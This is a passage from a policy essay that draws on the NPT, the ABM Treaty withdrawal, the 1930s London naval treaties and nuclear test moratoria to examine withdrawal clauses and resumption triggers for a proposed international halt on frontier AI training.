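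The plan's main advantage is that the Council would act before knowing which country would leave. In 2003 China could protect North Korea by preventing a decision. If Goldschmidt's resolution had already been in force, the duty to keep safeguards would have applied automatically, and China would have needed a new resolution to remove it, which the United States could have vetoed. But China could still have blocked any sanctions or use of force to make North Korea comply.

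A resumption trigger also has members agree on the consequence before they know whose conduct will bring it about. Goldschmidt's proposal would be less useful in a halt because the United States and China could each veto enforcement against themselves.

### Why little changed

The Council adopted part of this program in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events the departing state cited, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It made only requests of suppliers, encouraging them to reserve a right to demand the return of nuclear exports and urging them to require that safeguards on those exports continue even if the recipient ended its safeguards agreement.

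Ford, who was a senior State Department official until 2021, calls the resolution non-binding and notes that it was the only action anyone had taken on these proposals. No state has since given notice of withdrawal, so the Council's promise to discuss a withdrawal quickly is untested. Such a promise would not have changed much in 2003, when the obstacle was disagreement among the permanent members.

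Ford blames several groups for the lack of progress. He thinks Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey may want to keep their own options open, and that Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned states object because they regard the NPT as unfair for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they don't want the other members locked in while those five fail to disarm.

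He dismisses much of the non-aligned argument, but he does not want to block every withdrawal. He thinks it would be unfair to change the terms after states had joined on the understanding that they could leave. He also thinks a democracy that had lost its American protection and faced invasion by Russia or China could have a sound reason to leave. These objections weigh less against a halt whose exit terms are strict from the start, since every member would have accepted those terms when it joined. The non-aligned complaint would apply more readily to a halt that let the leading AI countries keep their advantage indefinitely.

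The parties had another chance at the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Its first draft outcome document included paragraphs on the right of withdrawal, which delegates discussed in committee, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript (2026). But the conference ended on 22 May without adopting a document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on language about Iran's nuclear program. It was the third in a row to fail, and the next is due in 2031. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president had already dropped a paragraph about North Korea's weapons from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected.

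During the conference, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, said his country was "not bound by the NPT in any case". He cited its constitution and its law on nuclear forces, according to New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure*, and South Korean officials noticed the new emphasis on domestic law. In September a North Korean vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). Twenty-three years after North Korea's withdrawal, whether it was valid seems to have no influence on what the country does.

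### Threatening to leave

North Korea's first notice of withdrawal worked as a bargaining move. Within three months the country had direct talks with the United States, and within two years it had a promise of fuel and reactors. When it gave notice again in 2003, du Preez and Potter could not tell whether it wanted another deal or had decided to build a bomb.

That uncertainty makes a notice hard to answer. Harsh sanctions might push a bluffing government out of the treaty, while concessions might reward the bluff or give a determined government more time. China therefore had some reason to prefer talks, and the 1994 deal did freeze plutonium production for eight years. But North Korea offered no inspections during the notice period in 1993, and it expelled the inspectors before it gave notice in 2003. Governments that negotiate during a notice period need inspectors in place to know what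 is happening.

Iran has threatened to leave the NPT but has never given notice of withdrawal. For years it had warned that it might reconsider its membership if Western governments did not recognize what it saw as its rights under the treaty. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, an older legal analysis, explains that leaving would appeal to Iran because it would remove the main legal basis for calling its nuclear program unlawful. In June 2025, days after Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's foreign ministry announced that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty.

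Iran was still a party to the treaty at the 2026 conference, three months after the United States and Israel began a new war against it. It had not let inspectors visit the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to The Indian Express' *UN Conference to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*. Its UN mission warned that without nuclear disarmament "no future can be envisaged for the NPT", which was less direct than a threat to leave. Iran has thus gained some of the secrecy that withdrawal would bring, and it can still threaten to withdraw later.

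The United States or China could use the same tactic in a halt with much more effect. Either could give notice of withdrawal and demand a higher training limit, or an end to some unrelated trade restriction, in exchange for revoking it. Drafters could discourage this with terms that cut off chip supplies to any member that gives notice and require extra inspections before it returns to normal membership. But a halt would be worth very little without both countries, so the other members would probably still concede a good deal to keep either from leaving.

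## The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and its consequences

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted to build missile defenses that the treaty banned. It cited threats from terrorists and from countries outside the treaty, and did not accuse Russia of violating it. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that the United States had a right to make it.

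### What the treaty limited

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in May 1972, and each promised not to defend its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. According to the summary *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each could defend two areas, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one, with no more than 100 launchers and interceptors. The Soviet Union chose to protect Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but dismantled its defense system within a few months of deploying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002).

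The treaty also barred both sides from developing or testing defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Neither side could give other equipment, such as air-defense radars, the ability to counter long-range missiles, or test it for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service considered the rules on other equipment the most serious constraint on the Bush administration's plans.

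Countries may agree to ban missile defenses because a defense can make a first strike look survivable. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defense that can stop 200. The defense would be of little use against all 1,000, but if its owner struck first and destroyed 800, the defense could stop the remaining 200. The other country would see this danger and build more missiles, or feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. If neither country has a defense, each knows that the other could retaliate, so neither has much reason to attack.

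Some supporters of missile defense reject this account. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, quotes a senior Soviet military official as saying that the treaty seemed to have allowed "a considerably larger number of offensive nuclear weapons" than his country would otherwise have had. On this view, the treaty let the Soviet Union avoid an expensive contest in missile defense, where the United States led, and the Soviet Union spent the savings on offensive missiles.

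### A ground for leaving declared in 1972

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either side leave on six months' notice under the supreme-interests formula. The United States named one ground for withdrawal in advance. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces in full a statement that the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, made on 9 May 1972. He said that American supreme interests could be in jeopardy if the two countries did not agree on "more complete" limits on offensive arms within five years, and that this "would constitute a basis for withdrawal from the ABM Treaty".

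The treaty limited defenses indefinitely, but a companion agreement limited offensive missiles for only five years. If Soviet missiles then became able to destroy American missiles in their silos, the United States would have given up the right to defend its missiles. In his statement, Smith warned the Soviet Union that American restraint on defenses depended on progress in the next round of talks.

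The statement looks much like a resumption trigger, since it named an event, a deadline and a consequence, but the Soviet Union never agreed to it, and nobody defined how complete the new limits had to be. The consequence was also full withdrawal, with no provision for resuming specified work inside the treaty. The United States didn't legally need the statement to withdraw, because Article XV already let each side judge its own reasons.

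The five years passed without the agreement Smith had described. The two governments signed SALT II, a treaty on offensive arms, only in 1979, and the Senate never approved it. The United States still stayed in the ABM Treaty. According to the account that accompanies the text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), both sides agreed at the five-year review that the treaty had operated effectively, still served their security and needed no amendment.

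By 2001, the reason for withdrawal that Smith had declared, a lack of limits on offensive weapons, was out of date. The START I treaty of 1991 had limited those weapons, and President George W. Bush was offering further cuts. Citing Smith's reason would also have meant blaming Russia, which Bush was describing as a partner.

The United States therefore stayed in the treaty when the ground it had named in advance arose, and naming that ground did not stop it from leaving later for another reason. Similarly, a resumption trigger in a halt agreement would not stop a state from leaving for other reasons if the agreement also contained a supreme-interests clause. To make the trigger the only lawful route back to training, drafters would have to omit that clause, and the leading states might then refuse to sign.

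### The talks of 2001

The Bush administration first tried to persuade Russia to withdraw from the treaty together with the United States. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis on which to do so. President Vladimir Putin told the Financial Times that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal.

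If the United States and Russia had left the treaty jointly, Washington would not have had to claim that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, because two parties can end a treaty by consent. It could also have avoided sole responsibility for ending the treaty. Russia had less to gain from a joint exit because it wanted to keep the limits on American defenses.

armscontrol.ru's *What was new on START Web site?* (2001) recounts an August New York Times report that John Bolton, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, had given Russia until November to accept changes or face an American withdrawal. Bolton denied setting a deadline.

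Within the administration, Rumsfeld was the treaty's most outspoken opponent. Boese reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell was thought to be the least supportive of leaving without Russia, but Powell defended the decision once Bush had made it. He said the defenses would be aimed at "irresponsible" states and dismissed fears of an arms race with Russia or China.

Opponents of withdrawal doubted that the treaty was blocking anything the United States needed to do soon. Senators Joseph Biden and Carl Levin argued that it did not prevent any necessary testing. When the withdrawal took effect, Senator Jack Reed said that the technologies the treaty would have prohibited were "mere concepts that are years away" (Boese, 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). Even the missile silos that the Pentagon began building in Alaska two days later would have been legal under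 the treaty if they had been used only for tests.

General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, said leaving the treaty allowed the Pentagon to test new sensors (including a ship-based radar), work with other countries on missile defense, and deploy systems when they were ready. Apart from the tests, these were mostly freedoms to act later. A government in an AI halt might likewise withdraw long before it had a particular model it wanted to train.

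### The note of 13 December 2001

Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States sent formal notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the same day. Article XV required the notice to include the "extraordinary events" behind the withdrawal. In the text reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and that some were prepared to use them against it. It added that several states were developing long-range missiles. It had therefore concluded that it "must develop, test, and deploy" defenses for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

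The note does not name any of these states or groups. It does not allege that Russia violated the treaty, and it describes the relationship with Russia as "cooperative rather than adversarial". The United States thus justified leaving a treaty with Russia by citing events that had nothing to do with Russia's behavior.

Whether they met the standard in Article XV is debatable. The missile programs were certainly related to the subject matter of the treaty, but they had been under way for years, and the attackers of September 11 had used airliners. Biden said that the threats did not put the country's supreme interests in jeopardy, and he and Levin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat. Putin called the American reasoning "unconvincing" because neither terrorists nor rogue states had such missiles or were likely ever to have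 them. (He was wrong about North Korea, which tested missiles of intercontinental range in 2017.)

None of this affected the outcome. Biden admitted that the question would make a "nice legal argument" but doubted that it could stop the president. On the day of the announcement, Putin conceded the main legal point, that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances. He called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Lavrov (2001) sent Putin's statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001*.

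The United States also lost little support abroad from having to give reasons for withdrawing. In November, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, to support preserving the treaty, but American allies offered almost no criticism after the announcement. A European diplomat told Boese that their quiet reflected "resignation in the face of facts" more than agreement.

### Kucinich v. Bush

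On 11 June 2002, two days before the withdrawal took effect, a group of House members led by Dennis Kucinich sued to stop it. They argued that the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone. In their view, Bush needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses.

Bates, in *Kucinich v. Bush*, dismissed the case on 30 December 2002 without deciding whether they were right. He gave two reasons:

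- The 32 members had no standing to sue. Any injury was to Congress as a whole, and they had suffered no personal injury of their own. The House had also voted 254 to 169 to set aside Kucinich's attempt to raise the matter there, so he and his allies had "simply lost that vote".
- The termination of a treaty was a political question that courts could not resolve. Here he relied on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about the American defense treaty with Taiwan.

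The plaintiffs decided in January 2003 not to appeal (Arms Control Association, 2003). *Goldwater* had also left open whether the president could constitutionally withdraw from a treaty without Congress. The trial court ruled that he could not, the appeals court ruled that he could, and the Supreme Court threw out the case without a majority agreeing on why. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the courts had still not given a final answer.

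Other members of a halt should therefore assume that an American president could withdraw from it without Congress's approval. A lawsuit by a few legislators would probably fail again. A court might find a suit harder to dismiss if Congress had formally objected, since Bates noted that Congress had not claimed any role in ending the treaty. But the court would still need to rule before the notice period ended, and Bates took more than six months to decide the ABM case.

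### Russia's response

Russia had prepared its response two years earlier. START II, which the two countries signed in 1993, would have limited each to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. It would also have banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target. These missiles are especially dangerous in a crisis because one can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and because they are tempting targets themselves.

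When Russia's parliament ratified START II in 2000, it tied the agreement to the ABM Treaty. Article 2 of the ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, lists events that would entitle Russia to leave START II, including an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a threatening buildup of strategic weapons by states outside START II, and the deployment of nuclear weapons in new NATO countries. Another article prevented START II from taking effect until the United States had ratified a set of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty, but the United States never ratified them.

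On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that Russia no longer had to refrain from acts that would defeat the purpose of START II. It cited both the American withdrawal and the missing ratifications (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II*, 2002). The step was mostly symbolic because START II had never entered into force (Boese, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, 2002).

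Russia's law had many of the features of a good trigger. It named the event publicly and well in advance, the event was easy to verify, and Russia responded within a day. It failed to deter the United States because the response did the Bush administration little harm. A State Department spokesman said that Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. Russia had long complained that START II was unfair, and could now save money by keeping its old multiple-warhead missiles. Its threat was believable because ending START II suited Russia, but a trigger also has to permit something the other side wants to avoid.

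Earlier in 2001, Russian officials had threatened much more, saying that a unilateral American exit could cause more than 30 other arms agreements to collapse. Russia did not carry out the threat.

The two countries also used the notice period to negotiate a replacement for START II. Bush had at first only pledged to reduce American warheads, while Putin wanted the cuts put into legal terms. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, they signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each side to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. According to *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces* (Bleek, 2002), this was a cut of about two-thirds. The treaty did not ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

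### How much harm the exit did

Supporters of the withdrawal think events proved them right. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, predicted in June 2002 that it would not cause an arms race with Russia. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2012) said "the sky didn't fall", and speakers at the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* celebrated "significant progress on missile defense". The United States and Russia had also kept reducing their arsenals. In 2010 they signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

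Critics see the exit as the start of a slow breakdown in arms control. Alexei Arbatov, a leading Russian legislator on defense, called it an "extremely negative event of historical scale" on the day it took effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Seventeen years post-ABM Treaty withdrawal, where are we?* (2019) summed up what had happened since as "Nothing good!" By then the INF Treaty, which banned a class of shorter-range missiles, was about to end. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

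The critics' best evidence is a speech Putin gave on 1 March 2018. He presented several new strategic weapons and said Russia was creating them "in response to" the American withdrawal and the defenses that followed, according to RFE/RL's annotated transcript, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*. The weapons included Sarmat, a heavy missile with many warheads, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around interceptors. Putin complained that New START was losing its value because it reduced Russian missiles while American defenses could grow without limit, a problem the 1972 treaty had been designed to prevent.

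His account is self-serving, and it came less than three weeks before an election. In 2001 he had said that Russia could already overcome American defenses. He described Sarmat as a replacement for an aging Soviet missile, so Russia might well have built something like it anyway. But START II would have banned a land-based missile with multiple warheads, and Russia had made its adherence conditional on the ABM Treaty. The cruise missile fits his explanation better, since its main advantage over an ordinary missile is its ability to avoid defenses.

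Russia's mild reaction in 2002 is also weaker evidence than supporters of the withdrawal suggest. Its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, said at the time that American defenses were "virtual" and needed no immediate response, and Putin wanted better relations with Washington. A weak country may also postpone its response until it has the means, and Putin recalled in 2018 that Russia had been in debt, with its armed forces "in a sorry state".

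The later treaty failures are much harder to blame on the exit. Putin announced the suspension of New START in a speech that accused the West of starting the war in Ukraine, according to Janes' *Putin's speech to the Federation Assembly signals Kremlin's fear of population's discontent*. Relations might have collapsed over Ukraine even if the ABM Treaty had survived. The exit probably contributed to Russia's new weapons and to the loss of the ban on multiple warheads, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the collapse of the rest of nuclear arms control.

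### Leaving a halt when no member is at fault

The United States could leave an AI halt in much the same way. Suppose criminals used openly released models to attack American hospitals and power stations. Even if no member had broken the agreement and no rival had trained a forbidden model, the president could declare that the country needed frontier AI to defend itself, give notice, and begin training when the notice period ended. A new discovery could also lead to withdrawal if it suggested that a somewhat larger model would bring great military or medical benefits.

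Neither the law on breach nor a resumption trigger based on a rival's training would apply in such a case, so only a general withdrawal clause would let the United States leave. That clause would also let China leave for equally broad reasons. Drafters could narrow it by requiring the extraordinary event to be frontier training by another state, which would exclude the argument the United States made in 2001. But if each state still judged for itself whether such training had occurred, a state could still leave by making a false claim, and the narrower wording would mainly make doing so more embarrassing.

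China would have much less reason to stay calm than Russia had in 2002. Russia already had enough missiles to overwhelm any defense the United States could soon build, and the Pentagon did not expect to finish its first silos in Alaska until 2004. During a halt, China might have no comparable way to counter a much more capable American model, which could be ready within months. It would probably prepare to train as soon as it received the American notice of withdrawal, even if it believed that the United States was worried only about criminals.

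The two governments could try to agree on a replacement during the notice period, as Bush and Putin did. A higher training limit with inspections still in place would be far safer than no agreement. Such a compromise would be most likely to work if the departing government wanted only a little more computing power for a particular purpose. In 2001, Russia offered to modify the ABM Treaty, but by Putin's account the United States wanted to discuss only how to end it.

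## How conditional restraint has worked: warships, nuclear tests, missiles and AI companies

States have often made their restraint conditional on a rival's actions, and in several cases the rival then took the action in question. The closest precedents for a resumption trigger are two naval treaties of the 1930s, which Finke leaves out of his survey of comparable agreements. Each let members exceed particular limits in response to warships built outside the treaty, while the rest of the treaty stayed in force.

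### The London treaty of 1930

In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the end of 1936. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out of those limits. The *New Zealand Herald*'s *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936) says that the other three then added a "safeguarding" clause as an afterthought, mainly because they expected a Franco-Italian naval race in the Mediterranean that would threaten Britain. It became known as the escalator clause.

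Article 21, as worded in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a member exceed the treaty's limits if "in the opinion of that Party" new construction by a country outside the treaty materially affected its national security. The member had to tell the other members how much it would add and why, but it did not need anyone's approval or have to wait. The other members could then make a proportionate increase in the same kinds of ship.

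Britain used the clause in July 1936. It planned to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap, on top of the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed. The Herald reported that countries outside the limits had begun or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe, which Britain needed destroyers to counter. But Britain was also short of destroyers because its own fleet was aging, which had nothing to do with those countries. It had built most of its destroyers in 1917–19, and 117 of them were reaching the end of their service with only 27 replacements due.

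The United States "very reluctantly" claimed the same 40,000 tons. Britain had hoped to negotiate its increase amicably, but U.S. Secretary of State Cordell Hull preferred that it invoke Article 21, and he reserved the American right to a proportionate increase. Japan also wanted to keep extra submarines, although Britain had increased only its destroyers. The State Department replied that Japan could be the "sole judge" of its security needs but would have to invoke Article 21 itself. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British were not very alarmed by the 15,598 tons of old submarines.

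Britain had justified its increase by citing submarines in Europe, but in less than two months the increase had spread to the Pacific. The Herald suspected that the American and Japanese governments were really thinking of each other. The immediate harm was small, because all three countries were keeping old ships and the treaty expired that December. But the next naval conference had already abandoned limits on total fleet size, and they did not return.

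A similar clause in an AI halt could spread increases from one member to another in the same way. If the United States raised its training limit because of a non-member's project, China could claim a proportionate increase, and each might then watch the other more closely than it watched the non-member.

### The triggers in the 1936 treaty

Japan walked out of the next conference, so only Britain, France and the United States signed the second London treaty in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships until the end of 1942. Capital ships, mainly battleships, could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 14 inches.

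The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains four separate triggers:

| Article | Event | What members could then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A party to the 1922 Washington treaty fails to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest | Mount 16-inch guns | None |
| 6 | A member believes that another country's cruisers materially affect its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons | The usual four months' warning before starting a ship |
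| 25 | A non-member authorizes, builds or acquires a ship over the limits on size or guns | Exceed those limits as far as the member thinks its security requires | Three months from the first notice |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances that a member believes materially affects its security | Depart from its declared building program for the current year | Three months from the first notice |

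Article 4 came closest to being automatic. Japan, a signatory of the Washington treaty, did not accept the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. Japan's refusal was itself the trigger, so nobody needed intelligence about its shipyards. The text also fixed the new limit in advance, so the members did not have to negotiate it.

Article 25 was less precise. Its trigger was a yes-or-no question of fact, but the article appointed nobody to settle it. A member that wanted to respond had to state exactly what it planned and why, and all the members then had to consult to try to keep departures from the limits to a minimum. If they reached no agreement within three months, each could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's term. The article set no new ceiling, and it did not restore the old one if the non-member scrapped its ship.

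### The battleships of 1938

By early 1938 there were many reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for its plans and warned that without explicit assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic" (ibiblio). A week later Japan declined to give the information or the assurances, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). Japan saw "no logical reasoning" in the assumption that its silence meant it was building such ships, according to *DETAILS REFUSED* (Papers Past).

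Japan was in fact building one. It had ordered the battleship Yamato in March 1937 and laid the keel that November, three months before the allied note.

The three governments were not certain that Japan was building ships over the limits. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that France told the others on 1 March that it could not confirm any such construction. A week later, Hull (1938) conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limits. President Franklin Roosevelt initialed his approval of Hull's telegram.

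The three governments briefly had a chance to avoid escalation. The Japanese ambassador in London asked on his own initiative what assurances would satisfy them. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan had not built, was not building and did not presently intend to build ships over the limits. It also wanted Japan's maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and a promise of warning if Japan's plans changed. Japan would receive similar information in return, and nobody would have to publish the figures. Johnson reported that the British were not hopeful and thought it probably better to start the three-month period and talk while it ran.

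Hull thought Article 26 would be legally safer, because Japan's secrecy was plainly a change of circumstances whether or not the ships existed. But Article 26 covered only the building programs, so using it to build larger battleships would have required a strained reading. He soon agreed to use Article 25 if the others preferred it. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed to explain that Japan's refusal left the members "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain's formal notice gave much the same reason, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

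The members had therefore treated a refusal to answer as proof of the event in Article 25, which the article did not allow for. They were right about Japan, but a country may keep military secrets for other reasons. If a non-member's silence is meant to count under a halt agreement, the text should say so, as Article 4 did for Japan's refusal to accept the smaller guns.

The United States gave notice around the start of April. France said it would not invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, Papers Past's *NAVAL FORCE* reported. Hull wanted no upper limit on American battleships and threatened to act alone if the talks dragged on. On 30 June, as the three months ended, the three governments signed a protocol that set a new limit of 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit.

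Alfred Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure but that this was the lowest the governments could agree on. According to Hansard (1938), he promised that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany that day because the two countries had a separate naval agreement. Italy acceded to the new limit in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). A response to Japan had thus raised the limit for Germany, a far more direct threat to Britain and France.

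The consultation did achieve something. The United States began by refusing any ceiling and accepted one, and Britain set itself a lower one. But the ships they were responding to were much larger than the new limit allowed:

| | Standard displacement | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the 1936 treaty | 35,000 tons | 14 inches |
| After Japan did not accept the gun limit | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
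| After the protocol of June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Yamato's sister ship Musashi, as built | About 63,000 tons | 18.1 inches |

The estimates available in 1938 help explain the gap. According to NavWeaps, the British, French and German naval attachés in Tokyo all expected ships of about 45,000 tons, the Italian attaché expected slightly more, and the Soviet attaché thought they would barely exceed 35,000. An American attaché had reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for ships of up to 55,000 tons. The attachés generally expected 16-inch guns, and Japan encouraged the mistake by giving its 18.1-inch guns a false designation.

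Later American estimates were even worse. In October 1942, ten months after Yamato entered service, naval intelligence put the ships at 35,000 tons. In February 1944, experts studying an aerial photograph correctly concluded that one of them displaced at least 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Yet that August an official intelligence weekly still listed Yamato at 40,000 tons. The members had known enough in 1938 to conclude that Japan was over the limit, but they had little idea by how much. If a halt let members match a rival's training run, they would need to know how large the run was as well as that it had taken place.

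The delay did little harm. The members became free to build larger battleships nearly eight months after Japan laid Yamato's keel, but the ship took another three and a half years to enter service. The United States designed its Iowa class to the full new limit and began building the first ship in 1940. By contrast, a rival that trained an AI model for eight months before anyone could respond might already have finished.

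The members never returned to the treaty's limits. Article 25 freed them until 1942, and the outbreak of war in 1939 gave Britain and France a separate right to suspend the treaty. There is also no sign that the clause deterred Japan, which ordered the battleship Yamato a year after the three governments signed a treaty giving them the right to respond.

### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

Nuclear tests were suspended under a looser condition than these. In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, provided the Soviet Union also refrained. The talks began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested twice in the next few days. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept the suspension in place for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If he had resumed testing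 as soon as he was entitled to, there would have been no moratorium.

At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower let the formal US moratorium on nuclear tests lapse. On 29 December he said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. Britain also refrained from testing, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did. No treaty or inspections supported these statements.

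France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960 and three more over the next 14 months. Because France was a member of NATO, the Soviet Union could argue that a Western power had tested, while the United States could reply that a country outside the moratorium could not break it. The Soviet Union did not announce that it would resume testing until 30 August 1961, when it cited the French tests, the crisis over Berlin and Western military preparations. Khrushchev had already told his scientists of the decision in July. The French tests seem to have served mainly as a justification, which the vagueness of "Western powers" kept available for a year and a half.

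The evidence was not in doubt this time, because the Soviet government itself announced the resumption and the first explosion followed on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests before the end of the year, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October that remains the largest nuclear explosion ever.

President John F. Kennedy offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, then on 5 September ordered underground testing to resume. The first American test took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. Large atmospheric tests needed ships, aircraft and a site in the Pacific, and Kennedy also hesitated to add to the world's fallout.

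How quickly the United States could respond therefore depended on what it had kept ready. It needed two weeks to carry out a small test but far longer to mount a program comparable to the Soviet one, and by then the Soviet Union had finished its series. Members of an AI halt might likewise restart a modest training run within days of a violation but need months to match what the violator had prepared in secret.

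In March 1962, Kennedy concluded that the United States should "never" again offer "an uninspected moratorium". Restraint returned with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which American, Soviet and British testing moved underground, where it continued for almost three more decades.

### The 1992 law and the tests of 1998

In 1992 Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which stopped American nuclear tests for nine months and then allowed a small number for limited purposes. After 30 September 1996 it banned them altogether "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", a trigger that would end the prohibition. President George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1992. The United States had carried out its last nuclear test the month before, and Bush's successor, Bill Clinton, used none of the tests the law allowed.

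India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. Both governments announced their tests, and seismic stations around the world recorded the main explosions. The stations did not record the two very small explosions that India claimed for 13 May, so even in this case some details were in doubt. On the plain wording of the law, the first Indian test ended the American prohibition.

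The United States did not resume testing, although the event it had named as the condition for doing so had occurred. It had likewise stayed in the ABM Treaty when the condition it declared in 1972 for leaving was met. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so it would have learned less from new ones than its rivals would from theirs. It had also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and a return to testing would have encouraged Russia and China to resume their own tests. Clinton responded with sanctions, which another American law required once a country such as India or Pakistan had tested.

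Congress had made the sanctions compulsory, but the end of the testing ban only allowed the president to resume testing. For an AI halt, a trigger that permits resumption without requiring it would be safer, because members could continue the halt after a minor violation, as Clinton chose not to resume testing after these tests. But a rival that expected them to do so would have less to fear from violating the agreement.

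The law also had no way to restore the ban. A single test by a country that posed little threat to the United States ended the ban permanently, and the United States has since refrained from testing only as a matter of policy. North Korea's later tests made no legal difference because the ban had already ended. Congress could have required a test by Russia or China to lift the ban, or revived it after a year in which nobody tested. Drafters of an AI halt could include both provisions in a trigger based on training.

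### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that "because of other countries testing programs" he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The wording sounds like a reciprocal condition, but he did not say which tests he meant. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon in the twenty-first century.

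Trump then said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for nuclear explosive tests, said in early November that the planned American tests would not include nuclear explosions. If so, the order changed little, because the United States already tested its missiles and the other parts of its weapons.

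President Vladimir Putin responded within a week by asking his officials for proposals on preparing for nuclear tests. He had said in 2023 that Russia would test if the United States did so first. Each government was promising to follow the other, which can keep both from testing as long as they agree on what counts as a test.

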